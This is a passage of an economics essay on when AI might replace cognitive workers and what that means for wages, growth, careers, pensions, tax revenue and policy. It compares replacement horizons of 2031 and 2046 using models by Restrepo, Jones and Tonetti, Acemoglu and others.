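In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also expects labour's share of income to approach zero, but he is more optimistic about wages. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Energy supply is probably bottleneck work, and live performance may be supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

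Nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If the compute needed to replace an accountant costs $30,000 a year, that is the most an accountant can earn. Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages never drop below their level before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before.

This argument holds only if workers need nothing but their own skills. In Restrepo's comparison, the economy before AGI has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to exactly 0.50, which is what a worker earns in an economy without automation. The two results are therefore compatible, and Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover the extra 0.90 that workers earn from having so much capital to work with. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the AI economy competes for other scarce resources, such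 as land, though he expects AI to expand the supply of some of them.

His analysis also suggests that if the software is ready but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful and the software arrives one skill at a time, wages in each occupation can drop suddenly.

Compute may well be scarce in 2031. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, performs about 1.5 × 10^21, so at the low estimate it could match 150,000 people. Replacing 100 million people would take nearly 700 such sites. These estimates are very rough, and AI may need far less compute than a brain does. But a shortage could spread replacement over several years even if the software were ready in 2031. By 2046 there should be much more compute, and a new AI skill could spread through an occupation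 much faster.

### Why growth could stay slow

The economist Charles Jones thinks the hardest tasks will hold the economy back for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much GDP would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. They put software at about 2% of GDP and assume cognitive labour accounts for a third.

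| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred value, replacing every cognitive worker would raise GDP by only about 19%. Those workers used to earn 33% of GDP, so the extra output wouldn't be enough to replace their pay. But the formula assumes displaced workers stay idle. Output would rise further if they moved into the remaining jobs.

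Jones and Tonetti also simulate coming decades in which AI speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the private business sector, income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

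The results depend heavily on σ and on how fast machines improve. The speed of improvement is especially hard to measure, and Jones and Tonetti call their method "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to economists' belief in such weak links.

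Daron Acemoglu's forecast is lower still. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. According to Fortune (2024), he assumes that AI will meaningfully affect about 4.6% of US tasks within ten years and make them about 14% more productive. Multiplying these gives roughly his published total of 0.66% over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6%, which is higher because it includes more than productivity.

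The 4.6% is based on the assumption that AI remains a tool with limited uses. If AI could do 30% of tasks at half the cost, the same multiplication would give 15%. Even with today's kind of AI, Aghion and Bunel, in a study cited by Jones and Tonetti, change some of Acemoglu's inputs and find a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his. We therefore can't use Acemoglu's estimate to judge whether AI will replace cognitive workers, because he assumes that it won't.

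### What the economy shows so far

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposes looking for a break in economic data rather than AI test scores. The economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in information technology feed on one another and growth rises rapidly. Its signs would include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a growing share of information technology in the capital stock. Productivity growth was slowing, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, his tests rule it out before 2100.

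His conclusion holds only if the old trends continue, and his data predate ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of his signs and adds others. On 1 July 2026 it rated the evidence as strong on two of its 12 indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation". The neutral indicators included growth in output and in labour productivity.

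An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it reaches the top fifth of the values that would be likely if its trend had gone flat in 2010. Six of the 12 indicators do, compared with about two or three expected by chance. But several of the indicators tend to move together. The two that provide strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, also continue trends that began before modern AI.

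Economists disagree about whether recent productivity figures show an effect of AI. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, estimates that American productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average of 2%. It cites Jason Furman's estimate that roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of that year came from data centres and related spending. That spending adds to GDP before anyone uses the data centres to replace workers.

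CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent productivity gains with earlier ones. In the late 1990s, output grew about 5% a year, compared with a norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the financial crisis, productivity rose because working hours fell faster than output. CSIS thinks the recent gains look more like those after the crisis, so higher output per hour doesn't necessarily show that a new technology is working.

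Stephen Brown of Capital Economics is more convinced. He argues that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the earlier job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring during the pandemic, but cuts have continued while the industry booms. This is consistent with replacement by AI, but also with a shift towards data centres, which sell a lot of computing with few staff.

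The same dispute applies to young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Firms can shrink by halting hiring instead of dismissing staff, so new graduates would be hit first whether the cause was AI or a correction for earlier over-hiring. To separate the two, researchers could compare hiring in firms that adopted AI early with hiring in similar firms that didn't. If AI is the cause, employment of young people should fall most in the early adopters, and only in occupations where AI can do the work.

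### Why replacement may come later than the ability to replace

Firms could keep people for years after AI can do their work, because they first have to give the AI access to their records, write down what staff know from experience and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Much of the gain may also require reorganizing the work. Factories, for instance, got the full benefit of electric motors only after their owners had rearranged the machinery, which took decades.

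AI that can do a whole job may require much less reorganisation than AI that helps with part of one. An employer could give the AI an email account, the usual software and a manager, much as they would a new remote worker. Firms already know how to bring in a contractor or outsource a department. New firms could also start with almost no staff and undercut older ones that were slow to change.

This argument is strongest for ordinary desk jobs with clear results. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed person to sign, or where clients want someone they can hold responsible. AI may also need months to learn how a firm operates, as a new remote worker does.

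How quickly firms replace staff could change the date of replacement by years. Suppose AI can do an occupation's work at the end of 2031. Half the jobs will be left in mid-2038 if firms replace a tenth of the remaining staff each year, or in autumn 2033 if they replace a third. The forecast dates in the previous section mostly concern what AI can do, so replacement could come several years after them.

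### Careers and retirement

If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of workers retire each year, or 12.5% in 5 years and 50% in 20. An occupation can shrink at that pace without dismissals if employers stop hiring. The table shows what share of today's workers would lose their jobs before retirement.

| Jobs that disappear | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 12.5% | none |
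| Half | 37.5% | none |
| All | 87.5% | 50% |

If an occupation lost half its jobs over five years, it would be a crisis for its workers. Over 20 years, retirement could absorb the loss, but with no hiring in that time, the occupation would turn away as many newcomers as half its workforce. Those young people could choose another career if there were one, so the replacement of all cognitive work would be much harder to absorb than the decline of a single profession.

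The horizon also affects whether a degree pays. Suppose a four-year degree costs $150,000, including lost earnings, and raises pay by $20,000 a year. A student who starts in 2027 finishes in 2031. If AI replaces graduates that year, the student loses the whole $150,000. If it replaces them in 2046, the student has had 15 years of higher pay and comes out $150,000 ahead. Over a full 40-year career, the student would gain $650,000. Someone who starts 12 years of medical training in 2027 has more to lose, since they would have only seven years to work as a doctor before the end of 2046.

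### Pensions, taxes, laws and safety research

Replacement within five years would cut off workers' pension contributions long before most of them could afford to retire. Workers whose pensions are invested in shares might be partly protected, since more of the economy's income would go to the owners of capital. Many state pensions lack this protection because they rely on taxes on current wages.

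Suppose a government taxes wages at 20%. If wages make up 66% of income, it collects 13.2% of GDP. If they fall to 18% of income, as they could when wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, it collects 3.6%. It could make up the difference with an extra tax of about 12% on all capital income. Otherwise, GDP would have to grow almost fourfold to restore the lost revenue. That would take seven or eight years at 18% annual growth, but about 65 years at 2%. The weak-links case is therefore harder for a treasury, because wages could fall without enough growth to pay for support.

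Governments also get fewer attempts at legislation over a shorter period. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, one to come into force and two to evaluate, there is time for one attempt in five years and four in 20. Legislators with one attempt have to act before they know exactly which jobs AI will affect, while those with four can correct mistakes and copy what has worked in other countries.

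Safety research faces a similar limit. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish after the 2031 deadline but have 14 years to contribute before the 2046 one. Funding experienced researchers and testing current models makes more sense for 2031, when AI will probably resemble today's systems. A 2046 deadline strengthens the case for basic research that doesn't depend on current methods. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner than the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link, while faster growth requires automating nearly all of them.

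### Which policies suit which horizon

Restrepo mentions two ways to share the gains: a universal income, and public ownership of compute with the returns going to everyone. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation would help workers but reduce output by a growing fraction. They suggest that society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even when machines can do them. With enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising.

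| Policy | Replacement by 2031 | Replacement by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash support for displaced workers | needed quickly and for most of the workforce | needed for fewer people, since many will have retired |
| Retraining | may prepare people for jobs that AI takes next | has time to pay off, especially for physical work |
| Public fund that buys shares or compute | too small to pay much | can pay a modest income |
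| Shifting taxes from wages to capital | urgent | can be gradual |
| Slowing automation | gives workers and governments time they lack | costs more output the longer it lasts |

The difference between the two horizons is clearest for a public fund. If a government invests 1% of GDP a year and earns a return three percentage points above GDP growth, the fund will hold about 5% of GDP after 5 years and 27% after 20. Paying out 4% of the fund each year would then provide 0.2% of GDP at 5 years or 1.1% at 20. If replacement came within 5 years, taxes on capital would raise far more than the fund.

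Preparing for replacement too early or too late would be harmful. A government that expected it by 2031 might cut university places and pay people to retire early. If replacement took until 2046, the country would be short of skilled workers for 15 years. A government that planned only for 2046 could have most of its office workers out of a job in 2031 with no system to support them. The first mistake would greatly reduce output, but the second could leave millions of families without an income.

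If the same student has a 50% chance of replacement in 2031, a 30% chance of replacement in 2046 and a 20% chance of a full career, the degree is still worth about $100,000 on average, although the most likely outcome is a loss. A cheaper or shorter course would reduce that loss, as would learning skills useful in several occupations.

Governments can also choose policies that make sense whether replacement takes 5 years or 20. One is to tax income from wages and capital more evenly, so that revenue depends less on when replacement happens. Another is to pass a law now for support payments that start automatically if employment in a group of occupations falls by more than 2.5% a year for two years while the group's output keeps rising. Retirement alone can't absorb a faster decline, and the output condition would exclude most recessions. If replacement took 20 years, the payments might never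 start, in which case the law would have cost very little.
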